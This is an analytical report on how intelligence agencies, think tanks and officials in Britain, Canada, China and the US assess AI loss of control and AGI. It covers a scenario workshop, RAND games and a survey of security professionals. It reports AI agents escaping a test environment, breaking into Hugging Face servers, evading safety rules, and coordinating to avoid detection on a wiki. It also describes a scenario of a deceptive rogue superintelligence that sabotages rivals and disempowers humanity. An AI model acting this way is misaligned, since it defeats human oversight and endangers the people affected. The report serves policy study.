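- install security updates faster, since AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack on it;
- deal with old systems that no longer receive updates;
- enforce strong authentication and review who has access to critical systems;
- test their plans for responding to a breach, on the assumption that one will happen.

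*Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action on AI* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, described frontier AI as able to find and exploit vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed and scale. The agencies warned only about misuse by "malicious actors" and "adversaries", and never mentioned AI systems acting without human direction. They also urged organisations to use AI for defence, and admitted that the five actions they called for "are not new".

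Nineteen days later, OpenAI's agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers with no malicious person directing them. The advice would have been useful there too, because tighter limits on external connections make a network harder for both criminals and stray AI agents to break into, and harder for an agent to get out of. But the agencies had not given stray agents as a reason for the advice, so it doesn't show that they foresaw loss of control.

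The Five Eyes agencies' silence on loss of control is weak evidence that they are less concerned about it. Six agencies from five countries had to agree on the text, and they wrote it to tell executives what to fix. Loss of control, like terrorism, was outside its purpose. Other British officials were vaguer still. The head of GCHQ called AI "an unstoppable force", a phrase an AI enthusiast could also have used, in a speech reported in AM 920 The Answer's *UK cyberspying chief calls AI 'an unstoppable force' and warns about Russia*.

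### China's Ministry of State Security

The Ministry of State Security (MSS), which runs China's civilian intelligence and secret police work, has published warnings about AI since at least November 2023. Akin Gump's *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023) summarised a warning from that month, in which the ministry listed data theft, cyberattacks and threats to economic and military security. Antena 3's *„Amenință direct securitatea noastră”. Agenția de spionaj a Chinei avertizează despre riscurile*, which relays the Financial Times, described an article by the minister in September 2026 as the ministry's first public statement on AI, although the 2023 warning preceded it.

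For the next two and a half years the ministry's public notices covered similar risks. In August 2025 it warned that false and biased material in training data could endanger national security, as *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025) reported. In March 2026 it published a guide on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that had become popular in China. According to Swissinfo's *China advierte de riesgos de seguridad del popular agente de IA OpenClaw*, the ministry warned that attackers could take remote control of a user's device through the agent or steal data from it, and advised people to limit the agent's permissions and run it in isolation. In June it warned about services that resell access to AI models and may leak their customers' data, according to a translation in Sinocism's *AI Transfer Stations*. In each case the remedy was for users to be more careful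 with data or software.

The subject changed to loss of control after the Hugging Face break-in. On 5 August 2026, 央视新闻's *警惕AI"自作主张"！规避使用风险这样做* (2026), an article by the state broadcaster CCTV built around a new ministry notice, said that an OpenAI model had "失控出逃" (gone out of control and escaped). It described AI that evades safety rules to finish its task, and said the consequences would be unthinkable if this spread to government, finance or energy. CCTV credits the ministry by name only with the advice to users, so some of the stronger language may be the broadcaster's.

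The ministry told people not to use foreign AI tools of unclear origin, not to enter identity or bank card numbers, and to be sceptical of what AI generates. It told officials never to upload classified files. These habits protect users from leaks and false information, but they would not stop an AI agent from escaping a test environment.

On 17 September, the ministry returned to the subject of AI agents in a WeChat article about the OpenAI agents that had taken over a German programmers' wiki in May and June and posted more than 10,000 messages there. The article went beyond describing the incident to argue why groups of agents are harder to control than single ones. Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026) reports the ministry's argument that one agent crossing a line may still be controllable, but that when many agents meet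 and teach one another to avoid detection, a breach has already opened in AI's safety boundaries.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

Between these two notices the minister, Chen Yixin, published a longer article in the journal of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reproduces most of the six risks he listed. They are:

1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours, which threatens the country's political system and ideology.
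2. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and faster, and puts critical infrastructure at risk.
3. Foreign spies use AI to collect secrets, and Chinese users leak data to foreign AI products.
4. Certain countries use export controls, technical standards and closed models to hold back others.
5. AI disrupts social governance, through opaque algorithms, corrupted data and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible.
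6. AI changes warfare, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

None of these headings concerns loss of control or AGI. The fifth comes closest, but it is about laws and ethical rules failing to keep up with the technology. The second names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either against China. Antena 3 adds that the ministry did not warn of human extinction or ask Chinese companies to slow down.

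A signed article by the minister carries more authority than a WeChat post about a news story. Chen's article appeared only weeks after the Hugging Face case, and it was an obvious place to call loss of control one of the gravest dangers from AI if the ministry saw it that way. He instead put political stability first. This is reasonable evidence of the ministry's priorities, but it doesn't show that the ministry dismisses loss of control, since it published the article on the German wiki four days later.

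Chinese regulators have been more explicit. Version 1.0 of the main official framework covers risks from flaws in AI itself and from its use, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework*, an overview by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners. One category, ethical risks, includes the possibility that AI becomes uncontrollable in the future. Version 2.0, released in September 2025, makes preventing loss of control a guiding principle. On 1 September 2026, an official of the Cyberspace Administration set out five AI security risks. 界面's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) lists "失控" ("loss of control") among its keywords, but the news outlet chose these, not the official.

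The Chinese term is no more precise than the English one. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of "失控" for AI in Chinese writing. In its account, the word covers both a machine failing to work according to rules or human wishes and people losing the ability to operate and manage it. The first could describe an ordinary malfunction.

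There is much less evidence about how the Chinese armed forces view AGI. Chen's sixth risk concerns the military, but he wrote as a civilian minister and treated AI there mainly as an advantage in finding and striking targets. None of the statements above comes from the People's Liberation Army or its newspapers, so they do not show how Chinese officers regard AGI. Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026), an article by the news agency AFP, says that agents acting without oversight "would rank very high" among Beijing's concerns, but this is an estimate of the leadership's views and does not single out the military.

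### The risks compared

| Warning | Who or what causes the harm | Timescale | What the organisation committed itself to |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI5, October 2025 | People using AI now, and perhaps autonomous AI later | "The years ahead" | To think about it |
| Five Eyes agencies, June 2026 | People using AI | "Months" | Nothing specific |
| MSS notice, August 2026 | AI acting on its own, and careless users | Already happening | Nothing specific |
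| Chen Yixin, September 2026 | Hostile forces, foreign states and weak regulation | Already happening | Calls for monitoring, research and new laws |
| MI5, October 2026 | People using AI, and AI that can out-think people | Cyber threats now, the rest "not yet realised" or undated | A new assessment centre |

Both MI5 and the MSS have publicly described AI itself as a possible source of danger. McCallum raised it as a future possibility, before there was a prominent incident. The MSS took it up after an incident that had embarrassed an American company, and both of its examples were American. The MSS could lose interest if the next few incidents are less spectacular, or if one of them involves a Chinese model.

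### Do the warnings serve other interests?

Frightening the public helps security services justify their budgets, and a service short of AI specialists has a reason to advertise that it works on difficult problems. *Spook season with McCallum* (2024), an editorial in the left-wing British newspaper Morning Star about an earlier speech, said people should be doubly suspicious when unelected state officials make politically charged speeches. It complained that the evidence is always too sensitive to share, and that British services have publicised bogus evidence before.

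The case against the MSS is stronger. Jamestown Foundation's *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness* describes the ministry's WeChat posts as a campaign to teach citizens about threats and make them suspicious of foreigners, particularly Westerners. The August notice fits this pattern. CCTV added that investigators had to use a Chinese open-source model to trace the attack because leading American models could not process the malicious code, and it presented closed models as black boxes whose workings users cannot see. Antena 3 reported that Chinese officials were meanwhile warning Washington not to ban Chinese open-source models. Chen's article also contains industrial policy. His fourth risk is a complaint about American technology controls, and 联合早报's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* reports that his remedies included more research on chips and software and faster construction of computing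 infrastructure.

But an official can have a motive for a warning and still believe it, so the question is whether the motive alone would explain the warning. A service that only wanted money would probably choose a threat that legislators already fear and that it already handles, which for MI5 would be terrorism or Russia. Loss of control is a poor choice because it invites ridicule and because the AI Security Institute has at least as good a claim to any new funds. McCallum's hedging in 2025 also makes little sense as a bid for money. A wish for influence better explains his new centre, since whoever writes the shared assessment gains some power over the debate. However, he left decisions about the response to ministers.

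The Five Eyes agencies asked other organisations to spend money on their own security and take measures they should already have taken. The agencies may gain some standing as advisers, but they did not make up the claim that AI helps attackers. Their familiar advice suggests that they were using fear of AI to get organisations to do this overdue work.

The editorial's complaint about secret evidence is weaker for AI than for plots by Russia or Iran. Developers and outside researchers have published much of what is known about AI agents escaping control, so readers can check it without trusting MI5. For the same reason, readers learn little about AI from a spy chief's warning. McCallum may have no secret information about the alignment problem, in which case his speech shows only that the head of MI5 takes seriously what researchers have said publicly.

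The MSS's beliefs are the hardest to separate from its interests. It would have had good reason to publicise the Hugging Face attack even if it thought the danger of losing control of AI was small, because the story made an American company look reckless and a Chinese model look useful. A similar warning about a Chinese company's agents would be much stronger evidence that the MSS takes this danger seriously.

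## Scenario exercises on AGI: Canada, Britain and RAND

On 26 March 2025, about 30 people met in Ottawa for a one-day discussion of what AI could mean for national security by 2030. This was seven months before McCallum first spoke of AI that might evade human control. The participants were security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies. The hosts were the Privy Council Office (PCO), the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. The participants considered superintelligent machines controlled by companies, by governments and by nobody.

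Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios* gave a detailed account of the workshop in 2026. The participants had met under the Chatham House Rule, which allows people to repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The account therefore does not show whether a remark came from an intelligence official or a software engineer.

### Three variables and five trajectories

CIGI chose what the participants would discuss and sent them a background paper in advance. An adapted version of that paper makes up most of the published report. The paper reduces the future of AI to three variables: how fast capabilities grow, how reliably people can control AI systems, and how many organisations are at the frontier.

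For capabilities, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe five trajectories to 2030:

- **Stall:** AI is barely better than today, perhaps because of a global catastrophe such as a major cyber event.
- **Plateau:** AI beats people at many tasks, but progress slows before it can match them at all tasks.
- **Fast:** Progress continues at a steady pace. AI is not yet at human level in everything, but is on course to get there within years or decades.
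- **Accelerating:** AI speeds up AI research itself and reaches AGI, which the authors picture as a virtual worker able to do any computer-based job at expert level.
- **Exponential:** Many copies of AGI working in parallel produce ASI, which might become more capable than all of humanity combined.

The authors write that they could have used 2027 or 2035 instead of 2030, and that a different date would only change how likely each level of capability was.

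The paper defines controllability as how far users can rely on AI systems to do what they intend, and its assessment is pessimistic. Developers cannot fully see how today's chatbots reach their answers, and researchers have already caught some models deceiving the people who test them. One possible remedy is to use trusted, weaker AI systems to check stronger ones. Another is to build AI that gives advice but cannot act on its own. The paper describes both as unlikely to be ready by the time developers can build AGI, and it cites experts who think people may never be able to control something far more intelligent than themselves.

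They also describe a loss of control that could happen even if every AI system does what its user wants. Companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to AI because those that refuse fall behind their competitors, and people eventually stop mattering to the economy or to politics. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment. It differs greatly from an AI agent breaking out of a test, and officials who discussed "loss of control" in Ottawa could have meant either.

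There could be ten or more companies with similar systems, one leader each in the United States and China, or a single project that nobody can catch. Stolen or openly published models would help competitors keep up. A project that automated its own research first might pull decades ahead in a few months. A government might also force its companies to merge.

### The five scenarios

Five trajectories, two levels of controllability and three possible numbers of actors give 30 combinations. CIGI selected five for the workshop.

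| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main risk | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI Stall | Slightly better than in 2026, more reliable and in use almost everywhere | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| 2. Precarious Precipice | Close to AGI and mostly controllable | Gradual disempowerment | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| 3a. Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable ASIs | War between those who control them | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of conflict |
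| 3b. Hyperpower | One controllable ASI | Global tyranny | Cooperate internationally so that ASI serves humanity |
| 4. Rogue ASI | One or more ASIs that nobody can control | The end of humanity | Cooperate internationally to prevent anyone from building it |

The paper describes AI Stall as very unrealistic, but includes it to separate the effects of wider use from those of better technology. In this scenario, anyone with a phone and an internet connection can afford AI. Attackers have benefited more than defenders in cyberspace and biological terrorism because defenders were slow to adopt it. Cheap autonomous weapons force armies to re-equip, although the richest states still end up with an advantage.

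In Precarious Precipice, AI agents complete work that takes human experts hours or days, and millions of humanoid robots work in factories. AGI is one breakthrough away, and experts disagree about whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. Countries lose economic and military ground if they adopt AI slowly, but adopting it quickly puts unreliable agents into their armed forces and financial systems. No country can choose a moderate pace alone, because its rivals are under the same pressure. A sudden advance could also upset nuclear deterrence, for example by letting one state find and destroy another's mobile missiles.

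The hypercompetition scenario assumes that people have learned to control ASI, and it has two versions. In the first, two companies in the United States, two in China and one elsewhere each have an ASI. A small group around the chief executive controls each company's ASI, and governments have either left the companies alone or come under their influence. In the second, the American and Chinese governments have each merged their country's AI companies into a state project. Neither side can be sure of winning a war, so the result might be a stable standoff, but the authors think the risk of miscalculation is especially high while the two are still racing. To prevent the corporate version, the authors suggest bringing AI companies under democratic state control before the companies can build ASI.

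A single controllable ASI removes the danger of war between ASI powers but gives whoever controls it the means to rule permanently. The paper expresses doubt that the checks and balances of even well-established democracies would hold, especially if the faction controlling the ASI also controlled the army. It therefore suggests placing the ASI under an international body that includes rival military powers, since each could threaten to retaliate if another tried to seize it.

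In the last scenario, an ASI pretends to share human goals while it depends on people. It recruits helpers through jobs, threats or persuasion, sabotages competing AI projects, and destroys or disempowers humanity once it can build and run its own machines. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it will probably be too late to stop such a system once it exists, so their priority is to prevent it through a binding agreement between the leading AI powers. As a fallback, they suggest plans to isolate or destroy the data centre, shut down much of the internet and keep society running on analogue backups. They tell governments that "in the case of rogue ASI, the AI is the enemy", which is blunter than anything in McCallum's or Gabbard's warnings. But that sentence is from the think tank's part of the report, and there is no sign that any official wrote or approved it.

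### Why neglected scenarios are not forecasts

Cass-Beggs and da Mota say that they concentrated on extreme scenarios because these are harder to deal with and usually more neglected, so CIGI's five are not necessarily the most likely. They think people are very unlikely to be able to control ASI, but they included a scenario in which people do because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

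Officials may neglect a danger because they have overlooked it or because they have correctly judged it to be remote, so a scenario chosen for being neglected could have a one-in-five chance of happening or a one-in-a-thousand chance. The share of scenarios that involve ASI, three of five, also depends on how CIGI divided them. Splitting Rogue ASI into two scenarios would have raised it to four of six. The share therefore doesn't show that anyone in Ottawa put the chance of ASI by 2030 at 60%.

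The recommendation to prepare is equally poor evidence of how likely officials think AGI or ASI is. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even if AGI or ASI had only a 5% chance of arriving within five years, governments would be irresponsible to ignore it, because the consequences would be so large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that preparation costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 1,000 units if ASI arrived. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units at a probability of 5%, and 5 units at 0.5%. Both exceed the cost, so an official who accepts this reasoning will favour preparation at either probability.

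The argument also assumes that preparation would work. Many participants who discussed Rogue ASI thought even extensive planning might fail, since people may be unable to imagine what an ASI would do. If preparation had only a one-in-a-hundred chance of preventing the loss, it would be worth 0.5 units at the higher probability and would no longer justify its cost. The case for preparing against smaller risks is stronger, because better cyber defences and better detection of new diseases would be useful in all five scenarios.

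The two researchers also make some judgements of likelihood outside the scenarios. They call a stall unlikely, say that AGI and ASI could be as little as one or two years away, and expect ASI to escape human control if it arrives soon. These are their own assessments. The participants' task, set out in the background paper, was to keep an open mind about the scenarios and ask "What if they occurred?" An intelligence officer could therefore have contributed usefully to the day's discussion without revealing that they thought ASI by 2030 was absurd.

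CIGI skipped the accelerating trajectory because its authors expect AGI to turn into ASI almost at once, through many copies working at high speed. None of the five scenarios therefore describes a world that stays at AGI level for some years, which might happen if chips or electricity ran short. Participants raised this possibility when they discussed a single American ASI, and some argued that energy, costs and supply chains would limit what the ASI could do.

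For the scenarios without ASI, CIGI used only the versions in which AI is mostly controllable, because weaker systems are easier to control and reliable systems would spread further. That left no separate scenario for uncontrolled AI below the level of AGI, the kind that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Cass-Beggs and da Mota did mention the danger within the Precarious Precipice scenario, and participants who discussed it worried that "autonomous agent collusion" would be a new form of attack that could lead to loss of control. This was a good guess, since agents later passed one another messages on an unsanctioned board. The latest work the paper cites dates from February 2026, so the point was probably not added with hindsight. It is not known whether an official or a company representative raised it.

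### What the participants disputed

Cass-Beggs and da Mota summarise the discussions in an appendix, which is the best available evidence of what the participants thought. It records no votes or probabilities and attributes opinions to "some", "several" or "many" participants, but it does show where they disagreed.

Participants disagreed about how much good ASI could do. Some said that all problems might disappear if an ASI supplied the solutions. Others replied that many global problems persist because governments lack the will to act on good ideas that already exist. They also disagreed about AI short of AGI. Some expected it to raise productivity, while others thought employers would demand more from their workers and cut jobs, causing unrest that would become a security problem.

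Participants also judged the same technology differently depending on who owned it. Those who discussed a single Chinese ASI found no benefits, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". They expected mass surveillance, the annexation of Taiwan and perhaps a third world war. Several were less worried about an American ASI, because they saw the United States as an ally with similar values. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed the alliance, some answered that Canada could only hope to be on the Americans' good side.

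Participants discussing an American ASI named nuclear confrontation as the main risk, because a rival might strike before the gap in power became too large. Others thought the United States might use its advantage to attack first, or that a coup might decide who controlled the system. They also noted that a rival that believed an ASI was close could start a war even if none existed. This fear is about rivalry between states, and even an official who thought superintelligence impossible could share it.

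Participants also disagreed about how widely to spread advanced AI. One observed in the closing session that the riskiest scenarios were those in which the fewest actors controlled ASI, and the workshop's general takeaways favour distributed control. But participants who discussed AI Stall worried that once many people had access to capabilities that used to require expertise, criminals and lone attackers would have them too. Measures against one danger can worsen the other, and the workshop did not settle how to balance them. The right balance probably depends on how capable the AI is, since misuse by individuals is the main concern while systems are weak, and concentration of power becomes more important as they get stronger.

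On Rogue ASI, participants considered drastic countermeasures such as electromagnetic pulses that would destroy electronics around the world. They recognised that these would cause mass starvation and the collapse of society, and so could be almost as bad as the threat. Some proposed talking to the ASI to find out what it wanted. Many preferred to avoid the situation through an international agreement, with compliance checks that would work even in wartime, but they recognised that competition between countries might keep development going.

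The participants also discussed deterrence. Some AI strategists have proposed that rival states deter one another from racing to ASI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, much as nuclear powers deter attack by threatening retaliation. One participant objected that mutual assured destruction works only if the two sides talk to each other, and that otherwise it is "just mutual destruction". The same participant did not expect mutual disarmament.

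Only one remark distinguishes the officials' attitude from everyone else's. Near the end, a contributor said that "tech people feel guilty, but intel people just engage with the risks". If this is accurate, the intelligence officers treated superintelligence like any other threat they were asked to plan for. That shows professionalism, but they would be just as professional about a danger they thought remote.

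### Whose conclusions are they?

Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe the report as a starting point for discussion, not an authoritative study, and write that the opinions in it are their own. Participants could comment on a draft, but the final text may not reflect the views of every participant or of their organisations, which include the PCO. No PCO official is among the authors.

The executive summary nevertheless states that "the overarching finding of this workshop" is that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including the possibility of AGI or ASI within five years. Because the summary draws on published literature as well as the workshop discussions, the appendix is needed to tell how much of this came from participants. According to the appendix, participants wanted preparation to begin immediately because many protective measures would help in any scenario. It does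 not report that they agreed on the five-year timescale, which fits the 2030 date in CIGI's background paper and the authors' reading of outside experts.

CIGI also had a position before the workshop. Its Global AI Risks Initiative, which Cass-Beggs leads, exists to promote the international governance of AI, and the scenario responses rely heavily on international cooperation. Cass-Beggs is well qualified to run such an exercise, as a former head of strategic foresight at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. But a hawkish defence institute working with the same 30 people might instead have recommended that Canada's allies build ASI first.

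By August 2026, at least one account of the exercise had dropped the qualifications. The Network for Strategic Analysis (2026), a Canadian research network, asked several experts to comment on the security implications of Canada's new AI strategy. One of them, Balkan Devlen of the Montreal Institute for Global Security, wrote that the PCO had co-hosted an exercise that "concluded governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years". He left out the disclaimer and the word "possibility", so a reader could easily believe that the PCO, the office at the centre of the Canadian government, expects AGI by 2030.

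Devlen used the exercise to support a broader claim that the dangers of irreversible harm from advanced AI keep the security and intelligence communities awake. He named loss of control, extreme concentration of power, war between great powers and catastrophic misuse. He also noted that more than thirty MPs and senators from different parties had called superintelligence a national security priority, but this is evidence about legislators, and the exercise is his only evidence about the agencies.

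Devlen's argument for preparing does not depend on what the agencies think. He argues that Canada should try to influence the rules now because it will not build AGI and will have to live with the decisions of those who do, although some people see this as a reason not to plan for AGI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota similarly recommend that countries without leading AI companies prepare agreements for the AI powers to join later. But Canada has little leverage over American or Chinese companies, and neither text explains why those governments would accept limits drafted by a middle power.

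The PCO's part was modest. It put its name to the workshop and gave it some staff time, so it thought the subject worth a day. Few offices would have done that in early 2025 if they regarded superintelligence as pure fantasy. But in the report, the PCO committed no money to follow-up work and made no public judgement of its own.

### Canada's AI strategy

The government had a good opportunity to act on the workshop when Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a national AI strategy on 4 June 2026. The Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) wrongly describes the strategy as making security and safety "paramount", and the Network for Strategic Analysis wrongly told its experts that the strategy did not address security or military considerations.

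*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a 50-page Government of Canada document, is mostly about jobs, training, data centres and Canadian companies. Its headline goal is for 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12%. But the first of its six parts includes several security measures. The government promises $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which is to track emerging risks, do technical research and evaluate AI models. It also promises to work with frontier AI companies and other countries to protect Canadians from "cyber and national security threats from advanced AI systems", and to work with the intelligence agencies to develop tools for cyber defence and threat detection. The strategy has less on the military, mainly a commitment to favour technology with both civilian and defence uses.

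The strategy never mentions AGI, superintelligence or loss of control. It comes closest in a profile of LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded to build safe AI that can oversee AI agents. The government's spending plans also show its priorities. The safety institute will get $50 million, the same amount as a programme to help artists and other creators use AI. Small and medium-sized businesses will get an additional $700 million worth of affordable computing power.

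The workshop's Precarious Precipice scenario included a warning to governments about adopting too much AI as well as too little, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommended identifying areas, such as critical infrastructure, where adoption might need limits. The Government of Canada, by contrast, presents low adoption as the main problem. It promises to keep people involved in important decisions by public servants and to certify trustworthy products, but mostly because Canadians who trust AI will be more willing to use it.

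The omission suggests that, 14 months later, the workshop had not persuaded the government to make AGI a public priority. It does not show that the PCO dismissed the workshop's concerns. The minister for AI, Evan Solomon, introduced the strategy as a plan for the whole economy, and Devlen hopes a separate National Security Strategy will deal with the gravest dangers.

The forum's other contributions show that Canadian experts do not agree on this. Da Mota (2026), who had co-written the CIGI report, did not mention superintelligence or the workshop. He argued that the greatest security risk from AI was an irreversible change in how people know things, for instance if Canadians stopped trusting their own sources of knowledge or officers lost the ability to make decisions without AI. Jennifer Irish, a former diplomat, and Dave McMahon, who has worked for the armed forces and both of Canada's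 main intelligence agencies, called the strategy a good foundation but wanted more action against disinformation and cyberattacks. They did not mention AGI either. Each contribution was only a few paragraphs long, so the contributors may have chosen the topics they knew best. Still, McMahon's choice does not fit well with Devlen's account of what worries intelligence officers.

### The government's own scenarios

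In February 2026 Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight unit, published four scenarios of its own in *Foresight on AI*. Its staff had led two of the discussion groups in Ottawa. *Foresight on AI* is meant for officials who use AI or make policy on it, and says that its scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts. The scenarios are called "AI everywhere all at once", "Wired for connection", "Algorithms in the shadows" and "Automation's ripples and riptides".

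The scenarios are about daily life in the mid-2030s. In the first, cameras and sensors measure how much an 11-year-old fidgets in class and report it to his parents. In the second, people let AI agents choose their friends and partners, and a newly married woman tells her wife that she has been in a relationship with an AI for three years. In the third, institutions have rushed to use unreliable AI, so a tenant cannot find out why an automated system keeps rejecting her applications.

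That third scenario includes small failures of control. A father asks his AI assistant to order a pizza and find a coupon, and the assistant hands over his biometric data to get one. Another user complains about a friend who posts too much online, and the phone blocks the friend. In both cases the AI pursues a goal in a way its user didn't want, which is an everyday form of the alignment problem. Consumer protection and better software would address these failures without an arms-control treaty with China.

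Policy Horizons Canada looked further ahead than CIGI, to about 2035, but imagined much less powerful AI. An outsider could overestimate Canadian planners' interest in superintelligence after reading only the CIGI report, or underestimate it after reading only the Policy Horizons scenarios. CIGI wanted scenarios that would test national security policy, whereas Policy Horizons wanted officials to question their assumptions about society, markets and public services. Both organizations therefore chose scenarios for the discussion they would prompt, and neither set is a statement of what the government expects.

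### Scenarios in Britain

The British government used a similar method before Canada did. Its Government Office for Science, which provides scientific advice to ministers, developed five scenarios for AI in 2030 around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The scenarios varied five factors: what AI can do, who owns and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. CIGI's three variables cover the first three, and CIGI treated adoption and world politics as background.

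The British scenarios have less extreme endings. In "AI Disappoints", the technology improves little and investors lose patience, much as in CIGI's AI Stall. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" is about automation and public anger, and "AI 'Wild West'" is about many moderately capable systems that criminals and hostile states can misuse. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", capable agents become freely available and cause accidents and deliberate harm. In the most extreme scenario, "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", a company claims to have built AGI, the evidence seems to support it, and developers find it increasingly hard to be sure they can keep the system safe.

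The British planners thus stopped at about the stage that CIGI skipped. Their most advanced scenario is about how a government should behave when AGI exists and still appears to be under control, a question that no longer arises if AGI turns into ASI within weeks. The difference could reflect the date, because AI improved greatly between 2023 and 2025, but it could equally reflect the audience. A science office that wanted departments across government to use its scenarios had a reason to leave out human extinction, because including it might have led some departments to stop reading.

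The scenarios are now mainly of historical interest. They show that, two years before McCallum's speech, a British government office was considering the possibility of AGI by 2030. However, it was a scientific office rather than a security service, and it gave no probabilities.

### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, has for decades used games to study crises. Unlike the Ottawa workshop, its "Day After" exercises on AGI, described in reports titled "Infinite Potential", require players to make decisions. The players take the roles of the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, receive news of a crisis, and must agree on what to recommend.

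In RAND's "Robot Insurgency" scenario, AI agents seemed to be involved in a series of destructive cyberattacks. The players' main difficulty was that they did not know who was responsible. If a foreign state had launched the agents, the president might threaten or retaliate against it. If terrorists had, the task would be to find them. If the agents were acting on their own, retaliation would be pointless, and the United States might need help from the country it suspected. The players could not settle on a response until they knew who was responsible, but they had to start making decisions before they had the evidence to determine this.

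The Hugging Face attack later posed a milder version of the same problem. Four days passed between the disclosure of the intrusion and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible. Nobody died, and no government had to decide during that time whether to retaliate. In a crisis like the one in RAND's exercise, a government could have made a serious mistake during four days of uncertainty about whether China was responsible.

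A game like RAND's can show that officials lack something they would need in a crisis, such as a quick way to tell an autonomous AI from a foreign hacker, or a direct line to their counterparts in Beijing. The Ottawa workshop was less suited to finding such gaps, because its participants could list several policies without choosing between them. But RAND wrote the crisis, and the players had to accept that it was happening. Their trouble in responding shows how hard the problem would be for the US government if it arose, but it doesn't show whether anyone in that government expects it to arise.

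## A survey of 111 national security professionals

In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), the think tank that published the severity scale for loss of control, asked 111 people in and around US national security when AGI would arrive and how likely loss of control and catastrophe were. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports their estimates. McCallum, Gabbard and the Five Eyes agencies had all avoided making such estimates, and neither the Ottawa workshop nor RAND's games recorded how likely participants thought the scenarios were.

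IST kept the answers confidential, so respondents had little reason to fear ridicule or tailor what they said to an audience. But they spoke only for themselves, and their answers did not bind any agency.

### Who answered

IST sent 350 invitations to people in its professional networks and others whom participants suggested, and 111 people completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The survey had more than 70 questions, including optional sections for specialists, and IST designed it to take 30 to 50 minutes. Most participants answered online and 16 answered in an interview. IST offered each participant $150. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about future risks, advised on the questions and supplied two of the report's four authors.

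Most respondents (87%) were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council. Among those with government experience, 47% had worked in the Department of Defense, 36% in the State Department, 33% in the Executive Office of the President and 21% in the intelligence community. Only about 20 respondents had worked in the intelligence community, so the survey is better evidence about the wider American policy community than about intelligence services.

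The 87% includes both serving and former officials. A serving official may have read this year's classified assessments, whereas someone who left in 2015 knows the agency as it was then and may now work for a company or campaign group with an interest in AI. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute said at the launch that many respondents were still in government, but she gave no number. The other 13% were academics, technologists and private-sector experts who had never served.

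About 93% of the respondents had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% worked on AI's risks and opportunities as part of their jobs. National security professionals who work on other subjects, such as the Russian navy, might answer quite differently.

### The main results

The table's descriptions of the questions closely follow the report's wording. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues calculated each percentage as a share of the people who gave a valid answer to that question, so the number of answers can be lower than the maximum shown.

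| Question | Result | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| The year AGI-like capabilities will emerge | 63% expect them by 2032 and 80% by 2035 | Up to 111 |
| The probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%, middle half 15% to 75%; 87% of respondents gave 10% or more | Up to 111 |
| The chance that, before 2050, AI causes a catastrophe with over 10 million deaths | 26% of respondents gave 10% or more | Up to 111 |
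| How much catastrophic risk society should accept in exchange for the benefits of AI leadership | 35% chose less than 1%, 26% chose 5% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to say | Up to 111 |
| The two previous answers compared | 61% put the risk at or above their own limit | 56 |
| The top three threats from AI to US national security | 72% included misuse by adversaries, 39% people gradually ceding agency to AI | Up to 111 |
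| How confident respondents were that people could get back control of an AI system that went beyond its assigned task in cyberspace | None highly confident; 48% said it depends entirely on implementation | Up to 42 |

### AGI by the early 2030s

The survey defined AGI-like systems as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and ASI-like systems as AI that significantly surpasses humans in all domains. Neither definition requires the system to act independently, so a respondent could expect AGI in 2032 and imagine it as an adviser that acts only with permission.

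For each forecast, respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event. The headline figures use the 50% year, so the 63% are respondents who thought AGI at least as likely as not by 2032. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, reports that the median respondent was 90% confident of AGI by 2040.

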